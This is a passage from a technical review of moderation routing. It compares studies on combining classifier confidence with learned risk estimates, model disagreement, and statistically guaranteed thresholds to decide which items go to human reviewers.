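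The main estimate comes from a linear model, or "head", that takes the language model's 2,304 hidden-state numbers after the last token of the answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. The other trained estimates use only the passage, question and answer, so they also work with commercial models that don't provide hidden states. The table shows the largest share of answers that could be automated using each score while keeping the automated answers at least 90%, 95% or 97% accurate. The last column shows results on six question-answering datasets not used for training.

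| Score | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% | At 95% on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head on hidden states | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 20.7% |
| Text only, random forest | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Text only, boosted trees | 0.80 | 75.2% | 17.8% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Text only, linear | 0.80 | 74.6% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 0.3% |
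| Laya, a decision model used without further training | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemma judging its own answer in a separate request | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 95% accuracy, the head could automate about four times as many answers as token probability could, although its AUROC was only 0.08 higher. Coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on whether the highest-scoring answers contain errors, while AUROC averages over the whole ranking. Of all answers, 19% were wrong and about 3% were both wrong and automated at that setting, so roughly one error in six went unreviewed.

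The three text-only estimates were no better than token probability at ranking errors, even with thousands of training examples. They are mainly useful when a model returns no token probabilities. Token probability worked well only when averaged over the answer alone. Averaging over the formatting and an explanation as well reduced its AUROC from 0.80 to 0.64.

The head's scores were too low at first, with an expected calibration error of 0.22. One reason is that training gave correct answers less weight because they outnumbered errors. Another is that each training question had only one accepted answer, while test questions averaged 1.7, so training counted some acceptable answers as wrong. Platt scaling, which fits two numbers to adjust all the scores, cut the calibration error to 0.006.

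These results support training an estimate on hidden states, but they come from one small model and a task that isn't moderation. The head had also trained on answers from the same datasets, while token probability, Laya and the prompted scores had not. It kept its ranking advantage on the new datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.73 for token probability. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study. They suggest that replacing the correctness labels with safety labels could produce a risk score, but that score would predict whether content is unsafe rather than whether the classifier is wrong about it.

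### Separating serious errors from minor ones

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) adds two models to a classifier to look for serious errors. The first predicts whether the classifier is wrong. If it predicts an error, the second predicts whether the mistake is minor, such as confusing two benign skin conditions, or serious, such as confusing a benign condition with a malignant one. When the predicted error is serious, the system automatically switches to the most likely class on the other side, for example from a benign class to the most likely malignant one. Both added models take only the classifier's probabilities as input, and both were trained on the classifier's outputs for its own training data.

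The researchers tested this on photos of cats and dogs, skin lesions and prostate tissue. On skin lesions, serious errors fell 34%, from 220 to 145 among 1,512 images, but one of the two kinds of serious error increased.

| Serious errors on skin lesions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign classified as malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant classified as benign | 67 | 70 |

All of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, while the system missed three more malignant lesions. The change would still be worthwhile unless missing a malignant lesion is more than 26 times as bad as a false alarm. On prostate tissue, however, misses fell from 136 to 115. On skin lesions, a simpler classifier trained only to separate benign from malignant was nearly as accurate as the full system, at 89.4% compared with 90.4%.

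The error detectors were weak. The correlation between their predictions and the actual errors was 0.42 for skin lesions, 0.32 for animals and 0.09 for prostate tissue, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The items they flagged were more often errors than those flagged by a confidence threshold, but judging by the published scores, they found only about 39%, 28% and 10% of the errors. The confidence threshold found at least half in each case. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates didn't compare the methods with the same number of items flagged, so their figures don't show which method ranks errors better.

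In moderation, a minor error might be labelling harassment as hate speech if both lead to removal, and a serious one might be labelling it harmless. An operator could send items with predicted serious errors to a reviewer instead of switching their labels automatically. The study did not test this, and the only sensitive content it used was medical images.

### How a risk estimate fails

A risk estimate can have the same blind spots as the classifier if both learn from the same reviewers' labels. Suppose these reviewers don't know a hateful code. When they check the classifier's decisions, they will mark its mistakes on posts that use the code as correct, and the risk model will learn that such posts are safe. The two models will then agree, which an operator could mistake for independent confirmation. Having specialists or people from the targeted group label some of the sample would help.

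The labels also become outdated. When an operator replaces the classifier, an estimate trained on the old one may keep flagging mistakes that no longer happen and miss new ones. This is fairly easy to fix if the policy hasn't changed, because the operator can run the new classifier on stored items it wasn't trained on and compare its answers with the existing human labels. If the policy has changed, people have to label the items again.

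An estimate may also be wrong about kinds of error that were not in its training data. At a threshold of 0.5, the answers that Alves and Vermeersch's head accepted were wrong 5% of the time on the original data and 12% of the time on the six new datasets, with a rate of 25% on one of them. On another, built from school textbooks, the head rejected 79% of the correct answers, which an operator would have sent to review unnecessarily. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people keep reviewing some high-confidence answers to notice such changes and provide new training data.

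## When a second signal adds information and when it repeats the first

The signal that finds the most errors on its own isn't always the best one to add to confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 errors in 20,000 decisions. Reviewers already see the 600 errors that fall below the confidence threshold. The other 400 are confident errors, among 16,000 automatic decisions. The operator compares two candidates for the second signal, A and B. Each raises 5,000 false alarms, 3,900 of them on confident decisions.

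| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found, out of 1,000 | 700 | 400 |
| Low-confidence errors found, out of 600 | 600 | 150 |
| Confident errors found, out of 400 | 100 | 250 |
| Errors that reach reviewers through confidence or the signal | 700 | 850 |

Signal A is the better detector alone, but most of the errors it finds are already being sent to a reviewer for low confidence. Among confident decisions, it flags a quarter of the errors and also a quarter of the correct answers, so it works no better than choosing confident decisions at random. Reviewers would find one error in every 40 extra items with A, compared with one in every 17 with B.

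### The test for added information

A second signal adds information if it predicts error among items of equal confidence. With $c$ for confidence and $s$ for the second signal, the condition is

$$P(\text{error} \mid c, s) \neq P(\text{error} \mid c).$$

If items with the same confidence have the same error rate whatever their risk estimate, no combination of the two scores can rank errors better than the best use of confidence alone.

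To run the test, an operator sorts checked decisions into narrow confidence bands and computes the signal's AUROC for errors within each band. An average near 0.5 means the signal repeats confidence or is noise. The bands have to be narrow because in a wide band the signal could score well just by tracking the remaining differences in confidence. The highest bands matter most and have the fewest errors, so they need the most checking.

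A low correlation with confidence is no substitute for this test. A random number has no correlation with confidence and adds nothing.

### Distance from familiar images

The first three studies here use images, not text or moderated content. Two of them test whether a model misclassifies unusual images more often than its confidence suggests.

Just before its output, a neural network represents each image as a list of numbers called features. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, examined several networks, including ViT-B/16, which has 768 features. The output layer and softmax reduce these features to a single confidence score, so different features can produce the same score. Similarly, a walker's position on a hill takes two numbers to describe, and the walker can change position without changing altitude by following a contour line. With 768 features, there are 767 independent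 directions in which a small change has almost no effect on confidence.

This means a second signal could add information, but it doesn't show that the information would help. The same argument applies to any single score, even a perfect estimate of error, and the other 767 directions might be unrelated to mistakes. Shin and Kim therefore tested different measures of distance, alone and combined with confidence.

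Much of the information that distance provided was already in the confidence score. When Shin and Kim used distance alone, AUROC was 5.6 percentage points higher if they compared an image with training images of its predicted class rather than with all training images. When they combined distance with confidence, this advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, probably because the output layer already uses the features that separate classes to compute confidence.

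The information that survived was in the rest of the features. Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, isolates it in four steps:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256.
2. Measure the distance between what is left of the new image's features and its 100th-nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
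3. Convert both scores to ranks among correctly classified validation images. The rank $s_m$ is the share of those images with lower confidence, and $s_r$ is the share with a larger distance.
4. Combine the ranks, using a weight $w$ chosen on ordinary validation images:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.9 and two images both have a confidence rank of 0.60. One has a typical distance (rank 0.50) and the other has a very unusual distance (rank 0.01). The unusual image gets the same combined score as a typical image with a confidence rank of 0.39, so it reaches a reviewer before the other image.

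Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks under 77 conditions each, for 385 in total. Seventy-five of the conditions were artificial corruptions such as blur, at five levels of severity. The other two were a collection of difficult photos and a collection of drawings and other renditions. The main measure was excess AURC, which is AURC minus the lowest value possible at the network's error rate. CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions on this measure and in 379 on AUROC, where it trailed by at most 0.0002.

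| Network | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, CANARY | Excess AURC, confidence alone | Excess AURC, CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.061 | 0.057 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.088 | 0.078 |

The gains are consistent but small, and they are largest where confidence is weakest. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, the one with the weaker confidence score gained 0.42 points of AUROC and the other gained 0.08. It is also less surprising than it looks that CANARY almost never did worse than confidence alone. Confidence had a weight of between 0.70 and 0.95, so the two rankings could not differ much, and the 75 corruptions alter the same photos, so they are not independent tests.

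Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't catch an image that looks like a typical member of the wrong class. Coded hate speech could cause the same problem in text. A hateful post made of ordinary words may have the features of a typical harmless post, in which case both its distance and the model's confidence would wrongly suggest that the "harmless" label was correct. None of these studies tested this.

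#### When adding distance made the ranking worse

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a small network to sort photos into ten classes and got the opposite result. The second signal was the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. A logistic regression combined this distance with confidence and the entropy of the class probabilities. AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.923 with confidence alone to 0.881 with all three. Confidence and entropy without distance scored 0.924, so adding distance caused the drop.

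The network made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. The table shows how many of them the system would automate.

| Coverage | Errors automated, confidence alone | Errors automated, all three signals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 34 |
| 70% | 43 | 111 |
| 80% | 98 | 171 |
| 90% | 283 | 286 |

Adding distance hurt most among the most trusted answers, where an operator would most want it to help. It also made guarantees harder to obtain. With 250 labelled images for setting thresholds, an operator using confidence alone could automate 71% of the test images with a statistical guarantee that the error rate was at most 5%. No threshold on the three-signal score met that guarantee.

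In principle, adding a second signal to confidence need not make the results worse, because the combination can give that signal a weight of zero. But the regression had only 76 errors to learn from, and it was fitted to predict the probability of an error rather than to rank answers. Gogulapati suggests that confident answers have nearly identical confidence scores, so even a little noise from the distance can reorder them. The correlation between the distance and confidence rankings was only about 0.39, so the distance did not simply repeat confidence, but the part that differed may have been mostly noise.

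Gogulapati did not compare answers of equal confidence, so the distance may still add information even though this combination failed. The experiment used one dataset, one training run and a simple distance. CANARY removes the directions that overlap most with confidence and chooses its weight to improve the ranking directly. Even so, Shin and Kim raised AUROC only from 0.792 to 0.796 on a network of the same type and a related 100-class photo dataset.

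#### Replacing confidence in medical imaging

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared plain confidence with eight alternatives on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds and retina photos. The alternatives included averaging several networks, measuring distance in feature space, and ConfidNet, the trained error predictor. None was consistently better than confidence at identifying errors. Averaging several networks made the answers more accurate but did not reliably make the remaining mistakes easier to find.

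This is good evidence against replacing confidence with a more elaborate score. It is weaker evidence on whether to use such a score alongside confidence, because Bernhardt and colleagues tested each score alone. In the example at the start of this section, signal B would lose that kind of comparison.

### Disagreement between two versions of a post

Disagreement is easier to obtain than feature distance because it doesn't require access to a model's internals. One way to measure it is to classify two versions of the same post and see whether the system would treat them differently.

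Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tried this on text that mixes Tamil and English. They used software to rewrite English statements about identity groups, some hateful and some not, in the mixed form. A multilingual classifier trained on the English versions gave each statement a hate score. The system allowed statements scoring below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review.

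Rewriting changed the system's action for about 27% of the 3,017 test statements. For example, it allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed version.

The researchers then compared two ways of handling the mixed versions. One replaced the two cut-offs with a single confidence threshold of 0.965, chosen using English text. The other kept the cut-offs but also sent a statement for review if its English and mixed versions led to different actions.

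| Rule for mixed-language statements | Hateful statements allowed | Harmless statements flagged | Statements sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cut-offs | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Confidence threshold | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Two cut-offs plus disagreement | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

Disagreement added a lot of information to the two cut-offs. It sent another 5.8% of statements to review, all of which the system would otherwise have decided alone. If half the statements were hateful, 57% of those reviews caught a mistake.

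Whether disagreement works better than the confidence threshold depends on the share of posts that are hateful. Disagreement used fewer reviews and missed less hate, but it flagged more harmless statements. If the same error rates held on a platform where 2% of posts were hateful, then for every 100,000 posts, disagreement would let through 26 fewer hateful ones and wrongly flag 1,372 more harmless ones. Because the two rules used different amounts of review, the table doesn't show which would work better with the same number of reviews.

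The test gave disagreement an advantage it wouldn't have in a live system, because the second version was the original English, the language the researchers had trained the classifier on. A platform would have to translate a mixed-language post first, and translation can lose the meaning that makes a post hateful. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues did not test translation. They also warn that extra review could delay posts from communities that often mix languages.

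### Disagreement between models

A platform can also give the same item to several models. Unanimous answers are usually more accurate than split ones, but some unanimous answers are wrong, and the platform can't identify those by counting votes.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, looked for such errors in panels of language models that judge other models' answers. The panels had between 5 and 17 judges and chose between two options by majority vote. The researchers' method, SCUR, estimates how risky each decision is without using any correct answers. It first fits a statistical model to the judges' probabilities, allowing for some judges to favour one option or follow the consensus more strongly than others. It then predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses and combines three signals:

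- how close the panel's predicted preference is to an even split
- how uncertain each judge is and how far its probability differs from the prediction
- how much the fitted model expects the judges to shift if someone swaps the order of the answers or changes the instructions, where the data include such changes

In one case, all the judges chose the first answer, although people had preferred the second. Nothing in the vote indicated a problem, but SCUR estimated the risk at 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because of the third signal.

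Ba and colleagues also ran a test close to the one for added information. They used only items on which the judges voted unanimously, so vote counts had an AUROC of 0.5 by design. SCUR had an AUROC of 0.693 for errors, compared with 0.621 for the judges' average confidence and 0.610 for the entropy of their average probability. SCUR therefore added information to the votes. It is less certain that SCUR added information to confidence, because items with identical votes could still differ in confidence.

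A second comparison used only items on which the panel's average probability for one answer was at least 0.8. On the benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, SCUR's AUROC was 0.676, compared with 0.596 for the best alternative. On a small instruction-following benchmark, SCUR's AUROC was 0.539, close to chance. Across all items in five benchmarks, the error rate in the most trusted half was 14.7% with SCUR and 17.4% with the entropy score. None of the benchmarks was a moderation task, and a panel of judges costs much more than one classifier.

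#### Agreement and coverage

Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, had three commercial language models label 6,000 sentences from a Korean dataset as environmental, social, governance-related or none of these, and give a confidence score for each label. When all three models agreed and confidence was at least 0.90, their labels matched expert labels 95.3% of the time, compared with about 80% for each model alone.

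The 80% and 95.3% figures aren't directly comparable, because the 80% covers every sentence and the 95.3% covers only those that passed the filter. With strict settings, the full system accepted 42% of sentences, and 94.6% of those matched the experts' labels. A fair comparison would use the 42% of sentences on which a single model was most confident, but Lee and Kim's results don't include it. When the system had to label every sentence and used a stronger model to settle the doubtful ones, it matched the experts on 82.7%, compared with 80.2% for combining the three models without the extra steps.

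#### Models that make the same mistakes

Agreement is much weaker evidence when models tend to make the same mistakes. Lee and Kim's figures suggest how large this effect can be. If three models are each right about 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right on about 51% of sentences and all three wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous label should be right at least 98% of the time. But unanimous labels matched the experts only 87% of the time, so errors among them were at least eight times as common as independence would imply.

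Ba and colleagues suggest that language models share errors because they learn from overlapping text and similar human feedback, but did not measure the correlation between errors. Models could also share errors because some sentences are hard for any model, or because the correct label depends on a rule they haven't been given. In one of Lee and Kim's examples, the model that settles disputes labelled a company's vision statement irrelevant, but under the experts' policy it counted as governance. Adding more models that don't know the rule would only make the wrong label look safer.

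The same could happen in moderation if an operator checks one language model with another. The available figures don't show how often models share errors on sensitive content, or whether models from different companies share fewer.

#### Predicting agreement instead of error

*A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) appears to show that measuring disagreement among models makes their stated confidence unnecessary. Eight models decided whether each of ten themes appeared in 71 interview segments. Four were versions of the other four that reasoned before answering. Zhao and Liu used the models' average stated confidence and "diversity", the entropy of the eight votes, to predict how strongly the models agreed. The best mix of the two signals they found gave confidence a weight of zero.

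But diversity and agreement come from the same votes, as the possible splits show.

| Votes | Agreement | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.54 |
| 6 to 2 | 0.750 | 0.81 |
| 5 to 3 | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| 4 to 4 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

The diversity of the votes determines their agreement exactly, so confidence adds no information about agreement once diversity is known. This overlap between diversity and agreement also helps explain the researchers' finding that the two signals together accounted for 97.9% of the variation in agreement between themes. The zero weight for confidence here does not show whether confidence predicts mistakes.

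Zhao and Liu kept weights of 0.6 for confidence and 0.4 for diversity, partly because this mix generalized better to other datasets. Experts who audited 242 of the automatically accepted labels overturned fewer than 5%. This suggests that the combined rule worked on a fairly easy task, but the audit doesn't measure how much each signal contributed.

### When confidence is enough

Even a signal that predicts errors may not improve decisions if the next decider would make the same errors. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum and colleagues worked out the best rule for a system in which one model can pass an item to another. Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability that the first model is right about item $x$, $p_2(x)$ the probability that the second is right, and $c$ the cost of passing the item on, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. The first model should pass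 the item on when

$$p_2(x) - p_1(x) > c.$$

Confidence is enough if it ranks items in the same order as this difference. That happens, for example, when confidence ranks the first model's errors correctly and the second model is equally accurate on every item. The rule also applies when the second decider is a person, as in these invented posts.

| Post | Confidence | Chance the classifier is right | Chance a reviewer is right | Gain from review |
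|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless post | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.00 |
| Post in coded language | 0.997 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Racist message quoted to expose the sender | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Joke that divides readers | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

If review costs 0.05, the system should send the coded post and the quoted message to a reviewer. A rule based on confidence would send the joke first, although review wouldn't help, and couldn't distinguish the coded post from the ordinary one. The confidence score is accurate for the joke but not for the coded post.

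Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations in which a trained score can do better than confidence. In the first, the second model is a specialist that is accurate only on some items, so low confidence in the first model doesn't mean that the second will help. In the second, some labels are wrong or arbitrary, and sending those items to the second model wastes effort, as with the joke. In the third, the data have changed since training, so confidence may no longer reflect the first model's accuracy.

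A second signal can therefore be useful even if it doesn't predict the classifier's errors, as long as it predicts which ones the next decider will correct. A signal that identifies a post's dialect might do this on a platform where only some reviewers understand that dialect. An operator can repeat the equal-confidence test to check whether the signal predicts the gain from review instead of the classifier's errors.

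## How to combine confidence and risk in one routing rule

A routing rule can use both confidence and estimated risk to choose between automation and review. If decisions are plotted with confidence on the horizontal axis and estimated risk on the vertical axis, the rule marks the region where the system acts alone. A confidence threshold is a vertical line, and the system automates every decision to its right, including confident errors. A good risk estimate places most of these errors near the top of the plot, where a second boundary can separate them from correct decisions.

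In the table, $c$ is confidence, $r$ is a risk estimate that predicts the probability of error, and $\tau$ and $t$ are cut-offs.

| Rule | Automate if | Automated region | Labelled data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals must permit it | $c \ge \tau_c$ and $r \le \tau_r$ | Rectangle in the lower right corner | Enough to set two cut-offs | Review volume grows because each signal adds its own false alarms |
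| Weighted score | $wc-(1-w)r \ge t$ | Everything below a sloping line | Enough to choose the weight $w$ and the cut-off | High confidence cancels out high risk |
| Model trained on both | $g(c,r) \le t$, where $g$ is the model's estimate of the probability of error | Any shape | Checked decisions from the whole plane, including many errors | The model learns noise when errors are few |
| Thresholds by category | $c \ge \tau_k$ for category $k$ | A different vertical line for each category | A sample for each category | Rare categories have too little data |

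Two invented decisions show how the rules differ. Suppose the first rule requires a confidence of at least 0.90 and a risk of at most 0.20, while the weighted rule uses $w = 0.5$ and a cut-off of 0.30. The first rule sends a decision with confidence 0.99 and risk 0.30 to review. The weighted rule gives it a score of 0.345 and automates it, although the risk estimate was meant to catch such decisions. The first rule also sends a decision with confidence 0.89 and risk 0.01 to review, even though it is probably correct, while the weighted rule automates it.

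Adding a risk cut-off to an existing confidence threshold can't increase the number of automated errors, because it only moves decisions from automation to review. It can still increase the error rate among automated decisions if the ones it removes are correct more often than the ones that remain. The operator also has to pay for the extra reviews or lower the confidence threshold so that fewer other decisions need review.

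A weighted score needs both signals on comparable scales, such as the ranks that Shin and Kim's CANARY uses. When the raw values matter, a better confidence score also helps. Wu and colleagues recommend adding the first-token probabilities of all the labels in the same class. This takes no more computation than using the top label alone, and the sum was better calibrated in their tests.

A trained model can learn that risk matters more at some levels of confidence than at others. If its output is a calibrated probability, the operator can apply the cost rule to it directly. But training the model requires enough examples of errors, and Gogulapati's regression had too few.

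Setting a separate confidence threshold for each content category suits an operator whose second signal measures sensitivity. A platform might require a confidence of 0.999 to leave up a post about suicide and 0.95 for one about football. The rule fails when the system puts a post in the wrong category. For example, if it classifies a coded threat as football talk, it applies the 0.95 threshold.

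### Meta's ranking of many risk models

Meta has combined many risk scores for each post. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company ranked posts for about 15,000 reviewers, who checked over 2 million items a day. Each risk model scored one type of violation, such as hate speech or nudity. Some were trained on reviewers' decisions, and others were simple rules that looked for particular phrases.

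Meta had first given each type of violation a fixed amount of reviewer time, which couldn't adapt when one kind of abuse surged. It then moved to a single general model, which was more accurate overall but less precise on some types of violation than the specialised models. The 2022 system used all the models. It rescaled each model's score $x_i$ to predict the severity of a violation and gave the post the highest result:

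$$\hat y = \max_i f_i(x_i)$$

A high rescaled score from one model was enough to move a post up the queue. The system also considered how quickly the post was gaining views. "Risk" here means the severity of a violation, not the probability that a classifier is wrong.

Meta knew the true severity only of posts that people had reviewed. The system therefore added a bonus to scores it had little data on, so that reviewers would see some of the posts with those scores and it could learn how reliable the scores were. This helped when users attacked black footballers in 2021 with emojis that are harmless in other contexts. Meta quickly built a model that flagged the emojis in discussions of football, and the ranking learned from reviews how much weight to give it. But someone first had to notice that the emojis were being used as abuse, because the ranking only covered posts that a risk model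 had flagged.

In an August 2021 test, the new ranking increased the value of the reviewed content by 13% with the same reviewer capacity. Meta calculated that value from the severity of each violation and the views it was likely to get. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the true gain could be small.

According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta could also send a borderline post to a reviewer after the classifier had removed it, depending on the post's type, its number of views and whether its violation score was below a manually set threshold.

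### Spending 30,000 extra reviews

The hypothetical platform from earlier allows 900,000 posts automatically, and 2,700 of them are harmful. Suppose it can now do 30,000 extra reviews. The results below are invented.

| How the platform chooses the 30,000 posts | Harmful posts found | Harmful posts still allowed | Reviews per harmful post found | Selective risk among the remaining posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
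| At random | 90 | 2,610 | 333 | 0.30% |
| Lowest confidence | 600 | 2,100 | 50 | 0.24% |
| Highest risk estimate | 1,600 | 1,100 | 19 | 0.13% |

Using the risk estimate finds 1,000 more harmful posts for the same amount of work, because two thirds of the missed posts use coded language, which the example assumes the estimate can detect. Raising the confidence threshold further wouldn't make up the difference, since 90,000 extra reviews in the earlier example found only 780 harmful posts.

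A weaker risk estimate would lose this advantage. To match confidence, an estimate has to rank 600 of the 2,700 harmful posts, or 22%, among the riskiest 3.3% of allowed posts. The next table gives the AUROC this requires, assuming that the estimate's scores for harmful and harmless posts follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the risk estimate among allowed posts | Harmful posts found in 30,000 reviews |
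|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 |
| 0.70 | about 370 |
| 0.78 | about 600 |
| 0.85 | about 950 |
| 0.93 | about 1,600 |

If the risk estimate's AUROC is below about 0.78, the platform would do better to raise its confidence threshold. That AUROC is hard to reach because it is measured only on posts the classifier was confident about. The text-only estimates that Alves and Vermeersch tested had an AUROC of 0.80, but across all answers, including uncertain ones. Even if an estimate kept that AUROC among allowed posts, it would find only about 690 harmful posts.

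The platform can also divide its reviews between low-confidence posts and high-risk posts. If every missed harmful post does the same harm and reviewers recognise every harmful post they see, the best split is the one where the last posts added from each group are equally likely to be harmful.

#### Google and Jigsaw's comparison

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to choose real comments for review with the same review budget. The researchers, at Google and its online-abuse unit Jigsaw, trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions to estimate the probability $p$ that a comment is toxic. One method chose the comments with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is closest to 0.5 and the classifier is least confident. The other, a common practice at the time, chose the comments with the highest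 $p$.

Reviewing the comments the model was least confident about, instead of those it scored as most toxic, gave the combined system a higher AUROC for separating toxic from harmless comments at every review budget, from 0.1% to 20% of comments. On the Wikipedia data, this change improved the result more than any change of model. But at larger budgets, choosing by toxicity found more mistakes per review. Kivlichan and colleagues think this is because the classifiers had more false positives than false negatives, so reviewing many flagged comments eventually caught more errors. On news-site comments, where toxicity was rarer, choosing by toxicity began to find more mistakes at a smaller budget.

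Their formula for combined accuracy shows why the measure matters:

$$\text{combined accuracy} = \text{model accuracy} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of comments reviewed, and review efficiency is the share of those comments the model would have got wrong. If a model is 96% accurate and reviewers read 5% of comments, 30% of which the model would have got wrong, accuracy rises to 97.5%. When the review budget was large, choosing comments by toxicity gave higher accuracy, while choosing them by low confidence still gave a higher AUROC.

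Both methods use the same probability, so the comparison did not test a separate risk estimate. A hateful post with a toxicity score near zero would be reviewed last under either method. The reviewers were also simulated and always right. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest reviewing a mixture of highly toxic and highly uncertain comments on platforms where only a moderator may remove content.

### Setting two thresholds within a review budget

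*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes how to choose thresholds under a limited review budget. The method uses the same pair of thresholds as the cost rule, but it caps the number of reviews instead of setting a price for each one.

The operator takes the probabilities for a batch of items and tries many pairs of thresholds. An item with probability $p$ adds $p$ expected errors if the system clears it, $1-p$ if the system flags it, and none if a person reviews it. The operator discards a pair if another gives fewer expected errors without requiring more reviews, then picks the remaining pair with the fewest expected errors within the budget.

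For accuracy, the best items to review are those with scores closest to 0.5. For F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful items found, the most useful items to review can lie on either side of the best single cut-off, in unequal numbers. That cut-off is half the highest F1 the classifier can achieve, so it is never above 0.5. In a simulation with 10,000 items, reviewing 20% of them allowed an F1 of about 0.93, and further reviews added less and less.

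One objective that Muric and Minton propose is to maximise the expected number of harmful items that the system or a reviewer identifies. This doesn't work by itself because a system can achieve the maximum by flagging everything. They note that an operator can avoid the problem by instead counting all correct decisions or weighting errors by cost.

The method assumes the probabilities are calibrated and reviewers are always right. Muric and Minton also applied it to their company's software for matching records and reported an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no correct answers for those pairs, so they calculated the F1 from the software's own probabilities. Equally confident software would have received the same score even if it were often wrong.

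### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An operator can avoid relying on calibration by checking thresholds on a labelled sample. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) covers methods that control a chosen error rate however good or bad the model is. One of them is Learn then Test, named after *Learn then Test* (2021). Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, applied it to moderation. For a platform that wants to limit the share of harmful posts among those it allows, the steps are:

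1. Choose the highest acceptable share, $\alpha$, and the acceptable chance of approving a threshold that exceeds it, $\delta$.
2. List the candidate thresholds from strict to loose before looking at the labelled sample.
3. For the strictest threshold, count the posts it would allow, $N$, and the harmful ones among them, $K$.
4. Calculate how likely it would be to see $K$ or fewer harmful posts if the true share were $\alpha$:

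$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

5. If $p$ is at most $\delta$, approve the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop.
6. Use the approved threshold that allows the most posts. If there is none, do not allow posts automatically.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 5%, $\delta$ is 10% and a threshold would allow 200 posts in the sample. If 5 of them are harmful, $p$ is 0.06 and the threshold passes. If 6 are harmful, $p$ is 0.12 and it fails, although only 3% of the allowed posts are harmful. Even with no harmful posts in the sample, a threshold needs at least 45 allowed posts to pass. If $\alpha$ were 0.1%, it would need 2,302.

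If the labelled posts and future posts are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability of approving any threshold whose true share of harmful posts exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$. This probability is over the draw of the labelled sample, so a particular batch of future posts can still exceed the limit by chance. The operator can also use pairs of confidence and risk cut-offs as candidates, provided they fix the order of the pairs in advance and train the risk estimate on other data.

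Messoudi and Mansar compared this procedure with two simpler ones, using 47 combinations of models and datasets and six limits from 5% to 50%. The tasks were moderating content, detecting attacks on AI systems, and filtering search results. There were no reviewers, so the system blocked or kept everything that fell on the cautious side of the threshold.

| How the threshold was chosen | Settings with a measurable result, out of 282 | Share of those above the limit on test data | Average excess, in percentage points |
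|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model's score as a true probability | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Choose the best threshold that met the limit on the labelled sample | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The middle method unsurprisingly exceeded the limit about half the time. It chooses a threshold right at the limit on one sample, so small random differences can push the next sample over it. Its average excess was small, but treating scores as probabilities sometimes failed badly. With a limit of 15%, treating them this way gave Jev, one of the models Mazzoni and Failla tested, an error share of 3.3% on one moderation dataset and 20.8% on another.

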